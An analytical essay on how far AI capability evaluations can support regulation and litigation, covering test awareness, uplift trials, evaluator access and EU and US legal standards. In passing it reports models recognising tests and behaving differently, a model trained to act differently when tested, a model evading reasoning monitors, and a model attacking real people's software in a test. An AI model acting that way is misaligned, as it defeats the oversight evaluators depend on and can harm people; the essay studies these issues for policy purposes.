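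These findings cast more doubt on tests of propensity than on tests of capability. A model that tries its hardest because it has recognised a test still shows what it can do, and the result would be too low only if the model deliberately underperformed. Bad behaviour in a test also remains informative. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people's software. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model appears to think the situation is a simulation.

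One remedy is to build tests from real use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes such a method from OpenAI researchers. Models in its simulations suspected a test about as rarely as they do in real use. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method's forecast was more accurate than assuming the previous rate in 8 of 11 comparisons. It also beat forecasts from deliberately difficult prompts in all 4 comparisons. These samples are small, and a method only as good as assuming the previous rate would win at least 8 of 11 comparisons by luck about 11% of the time.

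The method is also limited because a model may notice when a simulated tool gives inconsistent answers, and because past conversations contain few examples of things that earlier models could not do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that limited internal use of a model for long tasks had revealed failures that existing tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from those failures, and restored limited access. Only a developer has the records for such work, although OpenAI acknowledges that governments and independent researchers also need ways to evaluate models under realistic conditions.

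Outside testers can at least find out which of their tests models easily recognise as tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides open software that measures how reliably models recognise evaluations and how recognisable each benchmark is. A regulator could give less weight to good behaviour in a test that every leading model recognises.

### Whether success in a test means harm outside it

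Human uplift studies come closest to showing whether a model would help someone do harm, and their results don't always match benchmark results. For example, models score higher than experts on tests of biological knowledge, but Hong and colleagues found no significant advantage for novices who used them in a laboratory trial.

That trial was too small to settle the question. By the usual statistical standards (5% significance and 80% power), it would have needed roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as took part, to detect even a doubling of the success rate. Finding only weak evidence of harm in such a small trial is not good evidence of safety, so the result would not justify a government relaxing a rule.

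Anthropic studied more expert users before it released Mythos 5.2. Teams worked with the model on one scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another about rare earths. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the first scenario and 14 of the 16 in the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5.

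Fifteen eight-hour working days is 120 hours, so the model apparently made the teams more than seven times as fast. But no report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the experts may have arrived much sooner at plans that would probably fail. Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging whether an idea was new or which technical details mattered.

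The design also makes the time saving uncertain. The results that Mowshowitz quotes do not compare teams using the model with teams working without it, and they rest on participants' opinions and graders' estimates. People who have just used a helpful tool are poor judges of how they would have managed without it. Still, the exercise covers specialists, which the novice trial could not. A model might be of great use to them even if it does little for a beginner who can't handle laboratory equipment.

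In AI research, some evidence comes from people's actual work. METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. Anthropic nonetheless decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached one of the company's autonomy thresholds. Mowshowitz finds that decision hard to reconcile with METR's estimate. The estimate refers to a newer internal model, but he considers that model reasonably close to Mythos 5.2 in capability. Even evidence of real effects doesn't settle a legal or safety question unless people have agreed in advance how large an effect would count.

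A regulator may reply that waiting for proof of harm defeats the purpose of testing. By the time a trial's results are available, developers may have replaced the models it tested, whereas an evaluator can run a benchmark in hours, before a model's release. Governments restrict many dangerous materials without a trial showing that criminals would use them successfully, and they could likewise treat a dangerous ability as a reason for precautions.

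That is a good reason to act on test results, provided that the official calls the decision a precaution and does not claim the test measured the harm. Better uplift studies would reduce the uncertainty. They would need more participants, a control group, and people with different levels of skill, and they should record partial progress as well as completed tasks. Researchers could also run benchmarks on the models used in each trial to learn, over several trials, which scores correlate with real help. A regulator could then use benchmarks with more confidence while waiting for further trials. Developers should also state beforehand which result would cross a threshold, something Mowshowitz found missing from Anthropic's biology assessment.

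### Whether outsiders can check

External evaluators often have little time. METR had three weeks to test o3 before its release in 2025, and AISI had even less with GPT-6.2 Astra. A hurried evaluator will probably build a weaker setup than an attacker could build later. Failing to elicit a capability is therefore weaker evidence that the model lacks it, though a success is as convincing as it would be in a longer test.

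Evaluators may also test a different model from the one the public gets. Before Mythos 5.2 came out, METR tested an early version of the underlying model that was better at AI research than the released one. This made the test more conservative, but testing an early version that was weaker than the released one would have made it less so.

Many evaluators have had only "black-box" access, which lets them send a model questions and read its answers. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that this is adequate for a preliminary assessment but increasingly inadequate for detecting deception, because models recognise the tests. Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from white-box access, which includes a model's internal activity, but other research supports its argument. In one study, researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, and could then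 make it act as it did with real users by adjusting its internal activations, which black-box access does not allow.

OpenAI has begun to give outside evaluators more access. On 16 November 2026 it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company. Depending on what each assessment needs, the assessors can get access to unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to staff. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Apollo is sending a team of six for four months. The team will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, whether models have tried to do so during tests or internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect such subversion.

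This is far more access than a few weeks of questions and answers would provide, but OpenAI keeps some control over what the public learns. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

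Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the pledge OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. Some former OpenAI safety researchers consider the terms unacceptable. The first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards, so they may add little to what outsiders know about a model's ability to help with weapons.

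Access to records is less useful if the records are hard to interpret. Evaluators rely heavily on models' written reasoning to find out why a run succeeded or failed. In AISI's tests of unreleased models, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). OpenAI found that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning.

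Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. Each additional person with a model's weights or source code is a security risk, and an assessor who publishes a working attack could cause the harm the test was meant to prevent. Working on the developer's premises, as the assessors at OpenAI do, deals with much of the security problem, but the developer still controls the assessment's scope and publication. A regulator with its own right of access, such as the European Commission, can look at material that a company would rather withhold, if it has staff who can understand it. Evaluators can also follow Apollo's plan to list the questions they could not assess, so that readers don't mistake an unexamined risk for a low one.

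### From "it can" to "it cannot"

The claims that officials and developers base on tests differ greatly in how much support a test can give them. From strongest to weakest, they are:

1. "It can do this." One genuine success is enough, once someone has checked the record for cheating and human help. Weak elicitation and test awareness can't explain a success away.
2. "It can do this reliably under these conditions." This takes repeated runs, and it applies only to defences and tools like those in the test.
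3. "It is better at this than another model." Both models need the same test and equally good elicitation, and the tasks must be hard enough to separate them.
4. "It helps people do this." The evidence has to include a comparison with people who lack the model. It applies to users with similar skills and goes out of date as models improve.
5. "It will behave well in use." Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence if the model may have recognised the test. Monitoring of real use is better, but most of it comes after release.
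6. "It cannot do this." A test can show only that the model failed in a given number of runs, with certain tools and a certain amount of effort. One success by a better-equipped team is enough to prove the claim wrong.

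## The legal weight of an evaluation result

A test can show that a model has an ability much more easily than it can show that the model lacks it. How much this matters in law depends on who has to prove what, and on what happens if they can't. The table shows each regime as of early December 2026. A pass mark here means a score that a model must reach, or stay below, for its developer to comply.

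| Regime | Who tests | Pass mark | What a result can lead to | Who can act | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | developer, usually with outside evaluators; the Commission can also test | none; developers set their own risk tiers | more safeguards, restriction or recall | European Commission | the developer shows how it complies; the Commission establishes a breach before it fines |
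| US federal government | CAISI and the NSA, mostly by agreement | none for release; a classified threshold decides coverage | early government access, requests to limit a release | Commerce Department, under export law | no rule |
| California | developer; outside evaluators are optional | none | published summaries, evidence in court | attorney general, courts | the state proves a breach; a victim proves negligence |
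| New York (from January 2027) | developer | none | disclosure | state authorities | the developer discloses; the state proves a breach |
| Illinois (audits from 2028) | developer; an independent auditor checks the company | none | audit findings | state authorities | the developer shows the auditor that it follows its processes |
| United Kingdom | AISI, by agreement | none | advice and publication | no authority | no rule |
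| South Korea | developer | none | reports to the science ministry, further safety measures | science ministry | the developer reports how it manages risk |
| China | service provider | yes, for content and refusals | registration of the service | state authorities | the provider shows its results |
| Australia (planned) | independent evaluators | undecided | undecided | a new regulator | undecided |

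### Duties to test and powers to act

In most of these regimes, a developer can break the law by testing badly but not by getting a bad result. China sets numerical pass marks, though they concern what a model says more than what it can do. The EU's Code of Practice is in between, because a developer must not go ahead with a model whose risk is unacceptable by the developer's own criteria.

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that the AI Act makes evaluation a legal duty without fixing its technical meaning, so providers have to define it while experts still disagree about methods. The paper discusses the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but the same is largely true of frontier models. To enforce a duty to test, an official has to show that the developer's methods weren't good enough, which will usually take experts on both sides, whereas enforcing a pass mark requires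 only a score from a fair test.

Different bodies often hold the power to measure a model and the power to act on the result. Britain's AISI can measure hacking ability very well but can't restrict a model. The US Commerce Department restricted two models in June 2026 without publishing any measurements. The European Commission is unusual in having both powers. Schwab and colleagues also found that prohibitions in the twenty jurisdictions they studied address the uses of an AI system nearly four times as often as its capabilities. Under a prohibition on use, a dangerous test result isn't a violation, so the authorities have to wait for someone to misuse the model.

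### Proving compliance and breach in the EU

Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, a provider can rely on the Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised standard, which is a European standard that a standards body writes at the Commission's request. A provider that followed a harmonised standard would get a presumption of conformity, meaning that the Commission would have to assume the provider complied on every point the standard covers unless it could show otherwise. No harmonised standard exists yet for the models Article 55 covers.

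The Code gives developers weaker protection than a harmonised standard would. Suppose a developer spends the recommended 20 business days on a cyber evaluation but gives the model no command line. If a harmonised standard had specified the tools and the developer had used them, the Commission would have to overcome the presumption of conformity. Under the Code, the Commission can simply ask whether the elicitation was adequate. Following the Code may still reduce a penalty, because the Commission must take a provider's commitments under it into account when setting a fine.

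According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The article doesn't specify how strong the proof must be. EU competition law is the closest model, since it also lets the Commission investigate and fine companies. In competition cases, Regulation 1/2003 puts the burden of proving an infringement on the authority that alleges it, and the courts give the company the benefit of the doubt.

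If the courts apply the same approach to AI, a bad score won't be enough for a fine. The Commission has to show that the developer breached a duty and was at least negligent, and a score only measures what the model can do. OpenAI's admission that it responded too slowly to early signs of the Hugging Face break-in is better evidence of negligence than a benchmark score. Anthropic could argue that it reasonably relied on Irregular, a specialist firm, to block internet access.

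The Commission may find it easier to fine a provider for obstruction than for a poor evaluation. Under Article 101, it can separately fine a provider for refusing access to a model, ignoring a request for documents or supplying misleading information, without having to prove that an evaluation was inadequate.

If the European Commission bases a fine on its own tests, it could also have to disclose something about them. Under its July 2026 procedural rules, the Commission must give the provider every document it mentions in its preliminary findings, with confidential details removed. The provider has no right to see the Commission's internal documents, so it is unclear how much of a test's design would be disclosed. The provider needs enough detail to contest the result properly, but too much would let developers prepare their next models for the test.

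The Commission can reopen a closed case against a provider if it had relied on incorrect information or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

### What the Court of Justice can review

The Court of Justice of the European Union can review all the Commission's decisions under the Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* page. For fines, the Court has unlimited jurisdiction and can cancel, reduce or increase the amount. A court with this power can substitute its own decision for the authority's, according to a document from the Court.

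Judges have less freedom when they review other decisions, such as a demand to withdraw a model. They check the Commission's technical reasoning but don't redo it. *On Crosswords and Jigsaw Puzzles*, an academic article on how EU judges handle scientific uncertainty, explains that the evidence must be accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and must be able to support the conclusion. The article adds that EU judges are generalists, and that scholars disagree about how closely they can examine specialist work.

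The European Commission, for example, classified some powders containing titanium dioxide, a white pigment, as suspected of causing cancer when inhaled. In 2022 the General Court, the EU's lower court, annulled the classification, ruling that the Commission had made a manifest error in judging whether a key study was acceptable and reliable (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025). France and the Commission appealed.

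In August 2025 the Court of Justice agreed with part of the appeal. It held that the General Court had gone too far in its review by substituting its own view on how to measure the density of the particles. But the annulment stood, because the EU's expert committee had not considered everything relevant to assessing the study (eco-INSTITUT, 2025). The judges did accept that one study can be decisive.

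Suppose the Commission makes a developer withdraw a model because the model took over a practice network in 12 runs out of 12. By analogy, the judges could not reject the result merely because they would have designed the network differently. They could annul the decision if the Commission had ignored that a misconfigured router helped the model, or that nobody was defending the network. AISI disclosed both weaknesses in its report on Zero Energy. An authority that relied on such a test could better defend its decision if it explained why the result still mattered despite them.

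The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on a capability evaluation. The Commission has not fined anyone under these rules, and by early December it had not opened the formal proceedings it was planning against OpenAI and Anthropic.

### How American courts review an agency's findings

In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act lets courts overturn an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and explain how they led to its choice. But in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, decided the same month, it told courts to be especially deferential when an agency makes scientific predictions within its own expertise.

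An agency that had run a careful cyber evaluation and explained the evaluation's limits would have a good chance of defending its decision in court, even if other experts disagreed. An agency that acted on a verbal report of a jailbreak would have more trouble. It couldn't use later tests to justify the decision, because under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943) a court judges a decision on the reasons the agency gave when it acted.

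However, these rules would have been little help to Anthropic in June. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export control decisions from review under the Administrative Procedure Act. A company can still argue that the Commerce Department exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts have interpreted statutes without deferring to the agency. A court could therefore have looked closely at whether using a model over the internet is an "export", but it could hardly have reviewed whether the evidence showed that Fable 5 was dangerous.

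A test that has no formal consequences is also hard to challenge in court. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), a court normally reviews only an agency's final action, one that determines rights or duties or has other legal effects. A report from CAISI probably doesn't qualify, even if officials later use it to persuade a developer to delay a release.

No American court appears to have ruled on whether a capability evaluation can justify restricting a frontier model. Legion LegalTech's lawsuit over the export directive might have led to a ruling on the government's powers, but the controls ended a week after it was filed.

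### Evaluations as expert evidence

In a private lawsuit, an evaluation would usually reach the court through an expert witness. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a federal judge must decide whether the expert's method is reliable enough for a jury to hear the testimony. The judge can ask whether anyone has tested the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers, what standards govern its use, and whether experts in the field generally accept it. Since December 2023, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 has expressly required the side calling the expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements.

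A model's successful attack on a practice network would do fairly well under this test, because other evaluators with access to the model can repeat it and the record shows what the model did. The expert would mainly have to rule out cheating and human help.

An expert who testified that a model *cannot* carry out such an attack would be in a much weaker position. Nobody knows how often better prompts or tools would have made the failed runs succeed, so the method has no known error rate. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed judges to exclude an opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great. A judge might therefore let the expert say that the model failed in 100 runs with certain tools, but not that it cannot carry out the attack.

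State courts have their own rules. Under *People v. Kelly* (1976), California courts generally admit evidence from a new scientific technique only if experts in the field accept the technique. Many methods for eliciting dangerous abilities are probably too new and too varied to meet that standard easily, though a judge might not regard every benchmark as a new scientific technique.

### Audits, bad results and negligence

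A person who sues a developer for negligence has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused a foreseeable harm. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars developers from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Mondaq, *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense*). They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and records of proper testing help them show that they acted reasonably.

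A known bad result makes harm easier to foresee. American courts sometimes describe reasonable care with a formula from Judge Learned Hand in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). The formula requires a precaution if B < P × L, where B is the burden of taking it, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose better monitoring would cost a developer $2 million and prevent an attack that would cause $500 million of damage. If the developer reasonably believes that the chance of the attack is 0.1%, the expected loss is $500,000, and it can skip the monitoring without being careless. If an evaluation then shows that the model is far better at hacking than expected, and the estimate rises to 1%, the expected loss is $5 million, and the developer would be careless to release the model without the monitoring. In real cases, nobody can calculate the probability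 of an attack precisely, and a capability evaluation provides only part of the information needed to estimate it.

A developer that skips an evaluation can still be liable, because negligence also covers dangers that a reasonable company would have discovered. A victim could argue that any competent developer would have run the evaluation. The developer's best defense may be that its carelessness didn't cause the harm, because the attacker could have done the same with a freely available model. Anthropic's finding that several weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done would be useful in such a case.

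California's SB 813 no longer offers the strong defence for certified developers that the law firm Pillsbury described in the 2025 version. In the enacted text reproduced by GovBuddy, only "the fact that an audit has been performed" to a recognised standard counts as relevant. The clause doesn't mention the audit's outcome. A developer could therefore cite the audit, and the victim could reply with the auditor's findings. Since a covered audit examines a company's internal controls, a score on a hacking test alone would have to be admitted under the ordinary rules of evidence.

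No court appears to have decided yet how a capability evaluation bears on negligence. The cases that California's attorney general and a legal nonprofit have brought against OpenAI over its agents' attacks could produce some of the first rulings on this question.

### Whether an unreliable result should bind anyone

*The Benchmark Ceiling* argues against giving evaluation results much legal weight, because rules that depend on scores have an unreliable basis if the scores reveal little about what models can do. The paper applies this argument to the EU's AI Act, the British evaluation regime and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked.

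This is a serious objection to treating a good score as clearance. It is less damaging to the rules in the table, because hardly any of them let a benchmark score alone decide whether a company may release a model. Flaws in a question set also don't cast doubt on an observed network break-in, once someone has checked the record.

Defenders of evaluation can also point out that the law often acts on uncertain science. In *Afton Chemical* (2010), the Court of Justice upheld EU limits on MMT, a metallic fuel additive, against a manufacturer's challenge. In the passage quoted by EUFJE, a forum of European environmental judges, the Court required the authorities to identify the possible harm to health and then assess the risk thoroughly, using the best scientific evidence available. If studies still can't settle how large the risk is, but real harm is likely if the risk materialises, the authorities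 may take precautions. By this standard, an inconclusive evaluation could support a restriction, but officials could not rely on uncertainty if they had not assessed the risk at all.

Another reply is that the law can make the developer bear the uncertainty. The AI Act already does this in places. A provider whose model meets the criteria for systemic risk can argue that the model poses none, but the provider has to prove it, as the law firm Taylor Wessing notes in *Obligations on GPAI providers*. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, would go much further. They want developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, such as that they have considered every serious threat, that the test tasks are good stand-ins for real ones, and that the elicitation was adequate. They say development should stop if the developer can't justify these assumptions or if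 the evaluation shows unacceptable danger.

There are good reasons to put the burden on the developer, which has the model, the records and the money for further tests. But Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accept that many of these assumptions cannot currently be well justified. If regulators applied their rule strictly, it could halt much of frontier development now, whether or not the models are dangerous. People who think a catastrophe is likely will see that as the right default, while others will see it as a ban and want regulators to accept a weaker justification where the potential harm is smaller.

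The proof required can also depend on what the authority wants to do, as it does in the AI Act:

- The scientific panel can alert the AI Office if it has "reason to suspect" a concrete risk, under the EU AI Act (2024).
- The European Commission can request measures to reduce a risk if its evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern".
- Before opening proceedings, it can keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement.
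- It can fine a provider only after finding an intentional or negligent breach.

The reasoning resembles Hand's formula. Suppose a model might cause €1 billion of damage. Monitoring that costs €1 million is worth requiring if it lowers the probability of the damage by more than 0.1 percentage points. A withdrawal that costs the developer and its customers €500 million would have to lower it by more than 50 percentage points. An uncertain test can often support the monitoring but not the withdrawal. The AI Act doesn't follow this logic consistently, because it lets the Commission request a recall where "necessary and appropriate" without setting a clear level of proof for such a costly measure.

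### The Validity Case

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes a way to decide how far a result can be relied on. Its "Validity Case" is a reasoned account of the evidence for one particular claim and one particular use of that claim. Whoever relies on the claim must justify it, with stronger evidence when an error would have more serious consequences.

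They developed it for claims about people based on the output of AI systems. For example, an employer may have a model that accurately predicts how long employees stay, and treat a short predicted stay as evidence that an applicant isn't diligent. The prediction doesn't establish that, because people also leave jobs over bad conditions or better offers.

Different explanations can fit the same observations. Mukundan and colleagues write this as p_q(o, z) = p(o)q(z | o), where o is everything the testers observe, z is the hidden property they want to know about, and q is an assumption about how the two are related. Many choices of q fit the observations equally well but lead to different conclusions about z. In a capability evaluation, for example, if a model answers none of 200 questions about assembling a virus, it may lack the knowledge, it may be withholding it, or the prompts may have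 been poor. Another 2,000 questions of the same kind wouldn't show which explanation is right, but training the model on the task or examining its internal activity might.

An assessor who has examined the evidence reaches one of four findings:

1. The claim has no defensible meaning, so its author must reformulate or withdraw it.
2. The claim is meaningful but the evidence is insufficient, so the institution must get better evidence, narrow the use or not rely on the claim.
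3. The evidence supports a limited use, and the institution may rely on it only for that use.
4. The evidence contradicts the claim or an important assumption has failed, so the institution must suspend its reliance and reconsider past decisions.

The assessor should not average the evidence into a single score, since a strong point could then hide a serious weakness. Where possible, the standard of evidence should be set before the tests begin.

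### Applying it to a claim about biological weapons

Suppose a developer wants to release a model without its biology filters and claims that the model "gives no significant help in making a biological weapon". Mukundan and colleagues don't discuss such claims, but their questions apply well to this one.

The claim is too vague to assess. "Significant" might mean statistically significant, which depends partly on the size of the trial, or large enough to matter. The developer also has to say who receives the help, what they could do without the model, and which version of the model they use. A better claim would be: "With this model and no filters, people without laboratory training are less than twice as likely to complete the main steps of making a virus as they would be with only the internet."

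The developer then has to show that its observations are relevant to that claim. Multiple-choice questions about viruses don't measure laboratory work. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues comes closer, and it found no significant advantage for novices who used models. But a weapon also requires steps the trial didn't cover, such as producing and spreading the virus.

Next, the developer has to consider what could undermine the conclusion. The trial was small, and its results are compatible with access to a model doubling the chance of success, so it doesn't establish even the narrower claim about the models it tested. The finding would be insufficient evidence.

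The result also wouldn't automatically apply to the new model, because the trial used models from mid-2025 and people with little experience. In Anthropic's later exercise, specialists thought that Mythos 5.2 had saved them a great deal of time, which suggests that skilled users could benefit more. Conversely, a model's high score in biology doesn't prove that it would help a novice. Mukundan and colleagues cite a study of 1,298 people in which those using language models identified medical conditions less accurately than those using their usual resources, although the models did well on their own.

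On this evidence, the assessor would probably not allow the developer to remove the filters. The trial could support the narrower claim that these models did not greatly increase novices' chances of success on the core tasks under the conditions tested. A regulator might use that to decide which risks to study next. If a larger trial later found that graduate biologists were three times as likely to succeed with the new model, any earlier decision that assumed otherwise would have to be reopened. The Validity Case should name in advance the person who can suspend the release and list the events that require a new assessment, such as an upgrade to the model or a new way to elicit its abilities.

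The regulator would have to prove that a model already on the market *does* give significant help in order to withdraw it on that ground, and the same trial wouldn't prove that either. When neither side can support its claim, the law has to assign the burden of proof. Mukundan and colleagues insist that an institution must not treat uncertainty as proof against a person, but they base this on human dignity and autonomy, which a model's release doesn't involve in the same way. A legislature could reasonably require a developer to prove safety before removing safeguards against mass killing, and an official to prove danger before banning a model that has those safeguards.

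The proposal is untested, and its authors want research on whether assessors would reach consistent decisions. For biological claims, officials could start by giving several independent teams the same evidence and comparing the uses each team would permit.
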